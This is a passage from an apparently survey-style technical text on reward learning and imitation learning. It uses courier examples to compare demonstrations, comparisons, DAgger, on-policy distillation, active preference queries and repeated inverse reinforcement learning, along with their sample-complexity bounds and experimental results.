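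People's answers gave results similar to the program's in most games, but clearly worse results in three. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of their other answers expressed a different goal. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

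Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first because they are passive evidence, while the learner can adapt its questions to what it already knows. Suppose a demonstration shows that the favourite café is one of the two by the harbour. An error-free comparison of those two then gives one bit. Before the demonstration, comparing any two cafés would have given only half a bit on average.

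They state as a theorem that asking for demonstrations first gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof is sound for a single question but not for several, because it doesn't account for how their learner picks each question for its immediate benefit. A series chosen this way can be less informative than another of the same length. In simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, their method learned rewards more efficiently than methods that used one kind of evidence or a different order.

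## Asking for the right action while the learner practises

A learner that can choose its questions can also ask about actions. In interactive imitation learning, the learner drives the round itself, and the courier says what they would do at each corner it reaches. The answers are ordinary expert labels, but the learner also gets them at corners it reaches by mistake, so it can learn how to get back on the route after a wrong turn.

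### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the best-known method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). For the courier, it works like this:

1. The courier drives a few rounds, and the learner trains a policy to copy the recorded moves.
2. The learner drives some rounds with that policy. At every corner the courier says which move they would make, but the learner carries out its own.
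3. The learner adds the answers to all its earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the policy that does best in a final test.

Suppose a policy disagrees with the courier on a share ε of steps. The policy can lose up to H²ε if ε is measured at the corners the courier visits, as in Ross and Bagnell's example, but at most μHε if ε is measured at the corners the policy itself visits. Here μ is the largest loss that one wrong move can cause if the courier takes over immediately afterwards.

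This bound comes from comparing two rounds. The learner drives the first seven steps in one and the first six in the other, and the courier drives the rest. The rounds differ only in who chooses the seventh move, so the second earns at most μ more, and only if the learner's move is wrong. Adding up these differences over all H steps gives μHε. With ε = 1% and μ = 2, going from a 20-step round to a 40-step round raises this bound from 0.4 to 0.8 and the bound for copying from 4 to 16.

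DAgger is designed to find a policy with few errors on its own rounds. Each new policy is the one that best fits all the answers so far. Under Ross and colleagues' assumptions, policies chosen this way do nearly as well, on average, as the single policy that fits best in hindsight, so at least one of them must do nearly as well on the corners it visits itself. In their experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

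The linear bound for asking and the quadratic bound for copying both take the error rate as given, so they don't show how the methods compare with the same amount of data. With N practice rounds and |Π| candidate policies, the bound on DAgger's loss is of order μH ln|Π|/N for a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues' bound for copying is of order R ln|Π|/N, where R is the largest total reward. If each step earns up to 1, R is at most H, so DAgger has the better guarantee only when μ is below 1.

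### Many depots, each informative only about itself

In principle, asking can't do worse than watching, because a learner that always makes the move the courier recommends reproduces a demonstration. In the worst case it can't do much better, because the SH²/N bound of Rajaraman and colleagues holds even if the learner sees the courier's move at every corner it reaches and revises its policy after every practice round.

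In the motorway task behind that bound, a wrong move ruins the rest of the round. Foster and colleagues show that asking may not help even when each mistake does little damage. Their hard case is equivalent to a firm with 100 depots. Each round, the worker is sent to a random depot and stays there for all 20 steps, putting parcels on the left-hand or right-hand belt. The correct belt for that depot earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing, so μ is only 1. The expert uses the left-hand belt at every depot, or at every depot except one.

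An answer at one depot gives the learner no information about the others, unless that depot is the odd one. With m depots, a learner that asks in at most m/56 rounds on average loses at least H/(8m) in some version of the task. This bound counts only the practice rounds in which the learner asks something, so it holds however many rounds the learner practises without asking. Even so, asking can improve on the guarantee for copying by at most a logarithmic factor.

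Suppose there are 100 depots and the odd one is equally likely to be any of them. A learner that asks only at new depots must ask at 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A learner that watches needs 298 demonstrations for the same chance, because many of them show a depot it has already seen. The learner that asks still has to practise for about 290 rounds, on average, to come across 95 different depots, but it needs the expert in only 95 of those rounds.

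The learner also needs only one answer in each round where it asks, while 298 demonstrations contain 5,960 moves. The theorem counts rounds with questions, not individual answers, so it doesn't rule out needing fewer answers. If the expert acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order √(σ²/N) also applies to learners that ask.

### Mistakes that the expert can undo

Suppose the motorway has an exit to the west, and a wrong turn onto it carries a penalty of only 2 if the learner leaves at once. A learner that copies has never seen the courier on the motorway, so it may settle on a direction other than west and stay there until the round ends. A learner that practises eventually ends up on the motorway, asks once for the right action, and knows to go west from then on.

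Foster and colleagues prove that this helps when the learner has separate choices to learn at each step. A version of DAgger then loses at most on the order of

(μ/N) × the sum over steps of ln(|Π_h| H/δ),

where |Π_h| is the number of candidate rules for step h. If the courier may make a separate choice at every corner and step and μ = 2, getting the loss down to 1 takes on the order of 5,800 practice rounds, compared with 56,000 demonstrations for copying.

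If the policy is the same at every step, 2,900 demonstrations are enough for copying, but the bound for asking is still 5,800 because the sum counts the same 100 choices twenty times. Foster and colleagues consider this case more relevant because nearly all practical systems use one network for every step.

A learner that can recover from mistakes can also avoid having to learn something complicated. In another of their examples, the courier first picks at random from the 500 good addresses among 1,000. A bad address leads to a yard with two gates, only one of which leads on. If the learner picks addresses at random, it has a 99.9% chance of reaching the yard within ten practice rounds. One answer there tells it which gate to take, so it doesn't need to learn which addresses are good.

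Learning the good addresses takes on the order of 1,000 demonstrations, but this bound covers only learners that must choose evenly among some set of 500 addresses. A learner free to repeat one recorded address every time would need only one demonstration. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived and expect a more complicated one to extend the bound to such learners.

### Knowing what moves are worth

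A learner may be able to represent what each move is worth but not the expert's habits. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that representing the moves' values is enough if the learner can ask the expert for the right action while it practises.

Suppose a courier delivers a parcel by choosing a street and then a door. The canal street and the main street are equally good, and the courier always takes the canal street, where either door accepts the parcel. On the main street only one of the two doors does, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that derives its policy from values has to choose equally valuable moves equally often, so it takes the main street half the time and picks the wrong door there half the time. It fails a quarter of the time, however many demonstrations it has, because the courier never takes the main street. The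 learner can solve this by asking once, on the main street, which door is right.

A learner that copied "take the canal street" would also succeed. But if the courier has an arbitrary habit like this at each of 100 depots, there are 2^100 possible combinations, even though only two sets of values are possible. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, in which every method that uses demonstrations alone needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

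The OVI algorithm learns the steps in order. For each step, it uses the policy it has learned so far to reach that point in many practice rounds, and asks the expert for one label each time. It then finds the candidate value function that scores the expert's answers above its own choices by the widest margin, shifts its choices towards moves that this function values highly, and repeats. The method works if the candidates include the expert's true value function, however many policies are possible.

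A variant of OVI needs on the order of H³R² ln(K/δ)/ε² labels for K candidate value functions and a loss of ε. For the courier, with 1,000 candidates and a loss of 1, that is about 37 million labels, ignoring constants and other logarithms. The guarantee is therefore of little use when a person has to give the labels, but it may be useful when the expert is a program.

Viano and colleagues prove that a learner that knows the reward exactly, but not the values, may still need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, even if it can ask the expert. The learner can tell from the reward which states are good, but it still has to find out which actions lead to them.

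They tested OVI on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two layers of between 2 and 64 units. Learners that copied got 10 demonstrations, and those that asked got 10 rounds of labels. With 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 units per layer. These results are over 50 random seeds and use a simplified version of OVI, with one policy for all steps, that the theorem doesn't cover.

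In an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI approached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger, although its behaviour never became more like the expert's.

### A teacher the learner cannot copy

Engineers often train a small language model, the student, using a larger one, the teacher. In supervised fine-tuning, the student copies the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies the probability that it would have written them. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that on-policy distillation helps mainly when the student cannot represent the teacher's policy.

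Their hard case has only one step. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem by an advanced method 99% of the time and by a simpler method 1% of the time, and both are correct. The student can't carry out the advanced method. It can use the simpler one or a faulty one that looks similar, but it doesn't know which is correct. On average, it has to see about 100 of the teacher's solutions before one shows the simpler method. If it instead tries a method and learns the teacher's probability of using it, that probability is 1% for the simpler method and zero for the faulty one, so a single try identifies the correct method.

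In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that a student with N demonstrations can lose on the order of C ln|Π|/N, up to a ceiling. C is the largest ratio of the best student policy's probability of giving an answer to the teacher's probability of giving the same answer, and it is 100 in this example. An ordinary expert label would not help here, because the teacher, when asked what it would do, would still name the advanced method 99% of the time. The benefit comes from asking the teacher about the student's own attempt.

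The teacher must also give higher probabilities to actions that earn reward. Suppose a dart scores if it lands above a horizontal line through the centre, and the teacher aims 2 units above the line and 2 to the left of the centre. A student that can adjust only its height matches the teacher's height and scores 97.7% of the time. Another student can aim only along the diagonal that runs up and to the right through the centre. It gets closest to the teacher's aim at the centre, where it scores 50% of the time, although it would score more often by aiming further up the diagonal.

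Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for an answer into α times the reward and a remainder. Their condition for success is that no student within ε of the best average score gains more than δ from the remainder compared with a reference student. If this holds, the average reward of any student within ε of the best score is at most (ε + δ)/α below the reference student's.

Their first experiments used teachers that the student could copy. They improved three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, then used each improved model to teach its original version. Students fine-tuned on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than this fine-tuning.

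Fine-tuning fell well short when the solutions came from elsewhere. The school mathematics solutions came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems. The puzzles used a set of correct answers instead, so the kind of data changed along with the teacher. The experiments don't compare the two training methods when both use the same teacher and the learner can't copy it, and Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for that comparison.

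They did compare two larger teachers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using on-policy distillation with both. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound on the student's loss was also smaller with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B.

Asking about one's own attempts can also be slower than watching demonstrations. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) study a student that sees only the teacher's probability for each answer it tries. If the teacher strongly favours one of 100 answers, the student needs about 50 tries to find it, while a single demonstration will probably show it. The student in Zhang and colleagues' example needs few tries because it has only two methods to choose from. If the teacher reveals its probabilities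 for every possible answer, trying and watching have the same optimal rate under Liu and colleagues' assumptions.

They also show that a method like DAgger can get stuck with a bad student when no candidate student copies the teacher exactly. The bad student keeps visiting a situation that a better student handles badly but would rarely reach, so the better student looks worse when judged on those visits. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to situations that the student being judged would rarely reach.

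### What an answer costs

The most informative question may be about a place the expert never visits. Suppose the expert is one of two couriers who act differently only at a depot that comes up in one round out of 1,000 and at a garage that neither ever visits. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can drive to the garage, ask for the right action there, and identify the courier from one answer. DAgger follows only candidate policies, so it never reaches the garage and can't tell the couriers apart until the depot comes up.

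But the courier then has to say what they would do in a place they don't know. A person may find that harder than driving a familiar round, and may answer less reliably. The bounds don't reflect this difference because every question counts the same.

*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) recommends questions about single states because full demonstrations are often tedious or impractical for the expert. It also warns that a learner with a wrong idea of where the expert goes will ask about states the expert rarely or never visits, and in its experiments such questions led to poor performance. Ross and colleagues offer a partial remedy: let the expert make some of the moves during early practice, so that the learner spends less time in states that only a bad policy would reach.

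In the example with μ = 2 and separate choices at every step, DAgger needs about 116,000 labels, while the demonstrations for copying contain 1.1 million moves. By these estimates, asking saves effort if giving a label takes the courier less than about ten times as much effort as demonstrating a move. If the courier would be driving those rounds anyway, recording them takes almost no extra effort, and answering even easy questions may be more work.

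## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A learner that asks for comparisons can also choose which ones to ask for, and this helps most when the answers are always right. Suppose the courier has a personal ranking of 100 cafés and never makes a mistake about it. There are 4,950 possible pairs, but the learner can find the full ranking with at most 573 comparisons by ordinary sorting. It places one café at a time by comparing it with the middle café of those already in order, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. No method can guarantee fewer than 525 comparisons, because identifying one of the 100! possible rankings takes about 525 bits and each comparison gives at most one.

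A learner that draws its pairs at random has to ask about nearly all of them. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in the ranking comes first, and there are 99 pairs of neighbours. After 4,916 random questions, the chance that all 99 have come up is only 50%.

### Questions that cut the map

Sorting treats the cafés as unrelated. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies items with known positions in a d-dimensional space, which a person ranks by their distance from an unknown point. For example, the courier may prefer cafés closer to home, and the learner may have a map of the cafés but not know the courier's address.

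For any two cafés, a straight line divides the map into addresses closer to one and addresses closer to the other. The courier's answer shows which side of the line home is on. The 4,950 lines cut the map into about 12 million cells, each corresponding to one ranking. Finding the right cell takes at least 24 comparisons instead of 525. In d dimensions, flat surfaces called hyperplanes replace the lines, and the number of cells grows like n^(2d) for n items, so the lower bound is about 2d log₂ n.

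Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds the cafés in random order. It asks about a pair only if the line for that pair crosses the cell where home must lie, and otherwise works out the answer from the map. Once it has ranked k cafés, this cell is usually tiny, and a new line crosses it with a probability of order 1/k². The next café can be compared with each of those k cafés, so on average the algorithm has to ask about 1/k questions, times a constant, to place it. The total for all the cafés is of order d log n, averaged over all possible rankings. Even in two dimensions, though, some arrangements of the cafés produce a cell with n − 1 sides, and the learner may then need n − 1 questions.

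Random questions are much less efficient. Every cell on the map has at least two sides, and the learner must have asked about the pair of cafés that defines each side. With 3,500 random pairs, it has at most an even chance of knowing the ranking. But this test puts random questions at a disadvantage, because the learner has to order even cafés that are almost equally far from home. An agent that only has to suggest a good café needs far fewer questions.

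The same geometry applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Each possible set of weights is a point, and a question about two rounds is a plane through the origin. Weights on one side of the plane favour the first round, and weights on the other side favour the second.

### Two ways to score a question

When people make mistakes, an answer makes one side of the plane less probable but doesn't rule it out. A learner can then choose its questions as follows:

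1. Draw many sets of weights that are plausible given the answers so far.
2. Use them to score a large number of candidate pairs.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest score.
4. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by the probability it gave to the answer, and start again.

Volume removal, an early choice for the score, favours the question that should eliminate the most probability. Its score is

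1 − (p₁² + p₂²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the plausible weights. The score is highest when both are one half.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical options always reach this maximum. The person picks each half the time, whatever their goals, so the answer reveals nothing. The researchers suggest that volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck at a more informative pair.

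They recommend expected information gain instead:

H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights),

where H is the entropy. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person is. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person knows.

In one of their examples, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate. The person's ideal speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second that the robot's speed differs from the ideal.

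| Speeds to compare | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 45% |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 7% |

All three questions have the highest possible volume removal score, although one is pointless and another is nearly pointless. The third question has the highest information gain and is also the easiest to answer.

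Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, with 100 random sets of weights and 500,000 candidate pairs. Information gain led to faster learning on every task. With information gain, the simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

They then tested 15 people on two of the simulations and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in mixed order, without knowing which method had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, people rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

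Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, and stop when no question is informative enough to outweigh its penalty. They state that this rule is optimal, but their proof treats later questions as fixed in advance. In the four-café example, if the courier always picks the favourite when it is on offer, the first comparison gives 0.5 bits and the second, chosen using the first answer, gives 0.7. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.55 bits per question, the rule stops before the first question, although two questions would give 1.2 bits for a total penalty of 1.1.

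### Asking only about what could change the decision

Information gain gives equal weight to every part of the reward, including parts that don't affect which policy is best. If every good round passes the market, for example, the courier's feelings about the market don't affect which round is best. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) therefore look for information about the best policy. Their method, IDRL, samples several plausible rewards and computes the best policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then chooses the question that should reveal the most about that difference.

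In one illustration, a robot collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Two policies might be best, and both collect the cherry while neither reaches the pear. The robot therefore only has to ask about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

IDRL had a large advantage when simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, a swimming robot trained with IDRL fell short of the best policy by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to give the most information about the whole reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The other methods asked many questions about parts of the corridor that didn't matter for the policy.

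The results were less clear elsewhere. IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain in a driving task. On eight standard control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few. It also needs much more computing time, about 40 hours for the corridor tasks compared with two or three for the other methods. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward learned this way may not generalise well to other environments. For example, if the city closes the bridge, the learner may need answers to questions it skipped.

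### What choice can gain when answers are noisy

Suppose the courier values an extra delivery at w minutes of driving, where w lies between 0 and 10. The learner can ask, "Would you drive x extra minutes for one more delivery?" If the courier never makes mistakes, the learner can halve the range of possible values with every answer and narrow it to a width of 0.1 minutes with 7 questions. If the learner picks x at random, it needs about 200.

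Most of this advantage disappears under the Bradley–Terry model. The courier is nearly indifferent when a question is close to w, and answers almost at random. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, even if the learner always asks the best question. The next table shows how many answers give a standard error of 0.1 minutes when w is 5. A larger β again means fewer mistakes. The chosen questions are all close to w, so the learner first needs a rough estimate of w.

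| β | Chosen questions | Random questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 200 | 12.5 |

Choosing which comparisons to ask for reduces the number needed by a constant factor, which is larger for more reliable people. The table also shows that the advice to ask easy questions applies mainly early on, when the learner knows so little that it can find questions whose answers it can't predict but that the person finds easy. Once it knows w to within the range where the courier hesitates, the only informative questions left are hard for the person too.

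The loss depends on the kind of mistake. If the courier is wrong equally often on every question, however close the options are, the learner can repeat each question and still halve the range. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) covers both cases with a lower bound for learning to classify items with error ε. The bound contains the term (1/ε)^(2κ−2), where κ describes how unreliable answers become near the boundary between the classes. The number of answers needs to grow only with log(1/ε) if κ is 1, but with 1/ε² if κ is 2, as it does for the courier.

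Wrong answers increase the number of comparisons needed, even when their likelihood doesn't depend on how close the options are. Finding the best of 100 cafés takes 99 comparisons if every answer is right. A bound in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) implies that finding it with 95% reliability takes at least 131 comparisons if 10% of answers are wrong, and at least about 11,500 if 45% are, even if the learner chooses each question based on all earlier answers.

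Using earlier answers to design queries can be worthwhile even if it reduces the error only by a constant factor. *Hebbian learning inspired estimation of the linear regression parameters from queries* (2023) gives a case of estimating d weights in a noisy linear regression where this reduces the error by a factor of about d. The error after k queries is proportional to 1/k whether or not the queries depend on earlier answers. For a related problem called adaptive sensing, the paper cites a result that the gain is at most logarithmic.

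### A bound for each problem

Whether the factor is 1 or 100 depends on the problem. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a bound that takes this into account. Their learner has a fixed list of pairs and must find out which option the person prefers in every one of them. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so an answer about one pair can also help with others. The difficulty of the problem is

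ρ* = the smallest possible value, over all ways of dividing the questions among the pairs, of the largest v/g².

Here g is the true difference in reward for a pair, and v is the variance of the estimate of g, multiplied by the number of questions. A pair is hard if its options are nearly tied or if few of the questions help to estimate their difference. The best division of the questions gives these pairs a larger share.

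To be right about every pair with probability at least 1 − δ, any method that achieves this on all such problems needs on average at least

8κρ* ln(1/(2.4δ))

answers. In this bound, κ is p(1 − p) for the most unequal pair, where p is the probability of choosing its better option. The main term in the guarantee for Zhao and Jun's own algorithm is also proportional to ρ*, up to logarithms, so it is close to the best possible when no pair is very unequal.

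Suppose each of 100 pairs concerns a feature that appears in no other pair. The courier picks the better option 73% of the time in 99 of them and only 52.5% of the time in the last. Zhao and Jun's bound, before they simplify it in terms of ρ*, gives at least 3,600 answers for 95% reliability. A learner that divides its questions equally needs at least 170,000, because it has to ask about every pair as often as the hardest one requires. If all 100 pairs were as close as the last one, every method would need at least 170,000. Choosing helps here because the learner can ask fewer questions about the easier pairs, though the hardest pair still takes just as many.

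An algorithm can't use the ideal division directly, since it depends on the rewards the learner is trying to find. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, in which the learner asks about the pair where the uncertainty in the estimated difference exceeds its size by the most. The learner stops asking about a pair once it is confident of the answer, even if it doesn't know how strong the preference is.

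Asking only about the pairs that look closest to a tie, a rule known as uncertainty sampling, can do worse than asking at random. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, the 40 hardest pairs had much in common. A learner using this rule asked mainly about those pairs and neglected the other features. It ended up confident about far fewer pairs than learners using the other methods, including random questions.

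### Savings in larger tests

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, found that learning a policy within 0.02 of the best took about 70 chosen questions, compared with about 200 random ones. Their simulated task had two steps, 20 states and a reward based on five features. A simulated person labelled actions as good or bad, with a more than 55% chance of being right on each question.

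These were labels of single actions rather than comparisons, and the learner picked all its questions before it saw any answers. It needed fewer questions because they covered the features well, not because it adapted to the person's answers. Kong and Yang prove that the number of questions needn't grow as the required accuracy increases, because their rewards are only 0 or 1 and the person is never close to indifferent. The guarantee fails if the person can be close to indifferent, as the delivery example suggests.

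Information gain is harder to compute for neural networks, because the learner needs many plausible versions of the whole network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes each version with 200 numbers instead of all the network's parameters. Zhou and Biyik tested this and four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per run and 12 runs per task. Of the three scores they tried for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five representations. Their method was among the best at predicting preferences and about five times as fast as training several networks. However, the policies trained on the learned rewards were about equally good whichever method had chosen the questions.

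The evidence for language models is mixed. Zhao and Jun tested their simpler rule on recorded preferences between chatbot answers, selecting 50 questions at a time and training only the last layer of a reward model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with this rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with five other methods, including random selection. They were also better at picking the best of eight answers, as judged by two other reward models, although some of these differences were within the margin of error.

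Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little or no benefit from choosing questions rather than drawing them at random when they trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons of the models' own answers. Other AI models made the comparisons. The main exception was Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random questions but not with chosen ones. Choosing the questions took about 20 times as long as drawing them at random.

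Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative. Their selection rule may also be part of the explanation, because it picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Those are the pairs whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently, so information gain and Zhao and Jun's rule would usually avoid them. Oh and colleagues tested no other rule, so their result doesn't show that those methods would fail too.

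### Batches, tired people and wrong models

A learner often has to ask many questions at once, because computing each new question takes time or because several people answer in parallel. This is less efficient than asking them one at a time. In the delivery example without mistakes, three questions in sequence reduce the range to an eighth, but three asked together reduce it only to a quarter. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, add that the questions that are most informative individually tend to be nearly identical, so a batch also needs variety. Finding the best batch would require considering every possible combination of answers, so they use a random selection method that makes similar questions unlikely to appear together.

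People may also answer chosen questions less reliably than random ones. Suppose a series of near-ties tires the courier, so that β falls from 1 to 0.5, while more varied questions would have kept it at 1. By the table above, the learner then needs 1,600 chosen questions instead of 1,000 random ones. The bounds don't allow for this because they assume that earlier questions don't affect a person's reliability.

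A learner that relies on a wrong model of mistakes can do even worse. If one in ten of the courier's answers is wrong but the learner assumes they are all right, halving the range seven times excludes the true value 52% of the time, and no later question can recover it. Repeating each question helps only if the mistakes are independent. For a person who would give the same wrong answer every time, Jamieson and Nowak propose a version of their algorithm that compares each new item with several others and takes a vote. It finds an approximately correct ranking with on the order of d log² n comparisons.

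## Choosing the tasks: queries by the learner and lessons by a teacher

A courier who works in a flat district cannot show how much they dislike hills, either by driving rounds there or by comparing them. Larian, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the possible rounds in an environment never differ in some combination of features, no amount of feedback about that environment can determine the weight on that combination.

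In the tram example, the city chose the second environment that resolved the ambiguity. A learner can also choose its own tasks if it can work out where it is still uncertain, and a teacher who already knows the goal can choose even better ones.

### A new task every day

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that serves the same person in many tasks. The person's reward in each task has two parts. The learner knows the part that is specific to the task, such as a bonus for parking in a particular space, but has to infer the part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy towards other drivers.

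A learner that can set the tasks needs very few. Suppose the courier's own reward depends only on the place, and is zero at the depot and between −1 and 1 at each of 99 other corners. The learner sets up an artificial district in which the courier, starting at a random corner, can either stay there for good or move to the depot for good. It also offers a bonus at each corner. The courier's own reward plus the bonus is at least zero if they would stay and at most zero if they would leave. Each task therefore halves the range of possible rewards at every corner at once. Four tasks are enough to find all 99 rewards to within 0.1, and seven to within 0.01.

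In general, the number of tasks grows with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states. However, Amin and colleagues assume that a demonstration reveals how often the courier's policy visits each state, averaged over all starting points, rather than showing a single round. In this district, that amounts to 99 answers per task, or 396 over four tasks. Like halving the range for comparisons, the method also assumes that the courier never makes a mistake.

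### Tasks that the learner doesn't choose

In the second version of the problem, somebody else picks the tasks and may try to make them as difficult as possible. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy loses more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates a better one. The learner tries to keep the number of surprises low.

The learner can stop causing surprises without ever identifying the goal. If every task is the same, it copies the first demonstration and causes no more surprises, although many rewards still fit that demonstration. It can cause a surprise only in a task where its ignorance of the goal matters, and such a task also reduces that ignorance.

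Amin and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of rewards, that contains every reward it still considers possible, and it acts as if the reward at the centre were true. After a surprise, it knows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so it discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the total number of surprises is at most

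2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For the courier's 99 unknown rewards and ε = 0.1 per step, this is about 119,000. The lower bound is of order d log(1/ε), and its construction gives the courier an average of about 120 surprises. Each task in the construction offers a choice between the depot and one other corner, with a bonus that makes the two equally likely to be better. The learner has to guess, and it learns about at most one corner per task. A learner that sets its own tasks can ask about all the corners at once, which is why d appears in this bound but not in the earlier one.

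Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, study nearly the same problem but add up the reward lost instead of counting surprises. In their example, a junior doctor proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior doctor chooses, but not why. If the options and the senior doctor's weights are vectors of d numbers with length at most 1, their method loses less than 13√d in total, however many patients there are. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient method was proportional to d. No method can guarantee a total below √d, because an adversary can offer d choices that each depend on a different weight, forcing the learner to guess each time.

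Their result also limits the number of surprises, since each one adds more than ε to the total loss. Rescaled to the courier's 99 rewards, it bounds the total loss by about 1,260, so with ε = 0.1 there can be at most about 12,600 surprises, about a tenth of the ellipsoid bound. For ε = 0.001 the ellipsoid bound is smaller, because it grows only with log(1/ε).

Real people demonstrate single rounds, and a round from the usual starting point may never reach the place where the learner went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over at that place. The learner averages a batch of such demonstrations before each update, which raises the bound on surprises by a factor of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithms.

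### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Often the learner can't redesign the environment but can ask the courier to start from a particular corner. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the learner has a probability distribution over rewards and knows the β of a Boltzmann-rational expert. It picks the starting point with the highest expected information gain, the measure that also worked well for comparisons.

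The obvious alternative, starting demonstrations where the expert's moves are hardest to predict, can fail completely. One of the paper's grids has a "jail" that nobody can leave, where all moves are equally good and the expert moves at random. A learner using an earlier method based on unpredictability always requested demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. With information gain, the learner found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

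With their method PAC-EIG, as with IDRL, the learner seeks only information that could change what it does. For each state and action, it tries to learn whether the action is better than its current choice and, if so, whether the difference is large enough to matter. It stops when, by its own beliefs, its policy loses less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee rests on an argument about information. As long as the learner isn't finished, there is a state where its current choice has at least a δ/S chance of being seriously wrong. The learner always chooses the action most likely to be best, so there is also a fair chance that it is right. The expert behaves differently in the two cases, so watching the expert in that state gives at least a certain minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually finish. The expected number of queries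 is at most

4.4 S²A³(A − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

For a courier with β = 2.4 and γ = 0.95, and a learner that wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is about 180 billion queries. In a simulated grid of 100 squares with two possible starting points, a version of the method needed about 50. This version gave more weight to states that the learner's own policy visits often. The theorem proves that the method finishes but doesn't help predict when. The guarantee also depends on the initial beliefs and on β being right.

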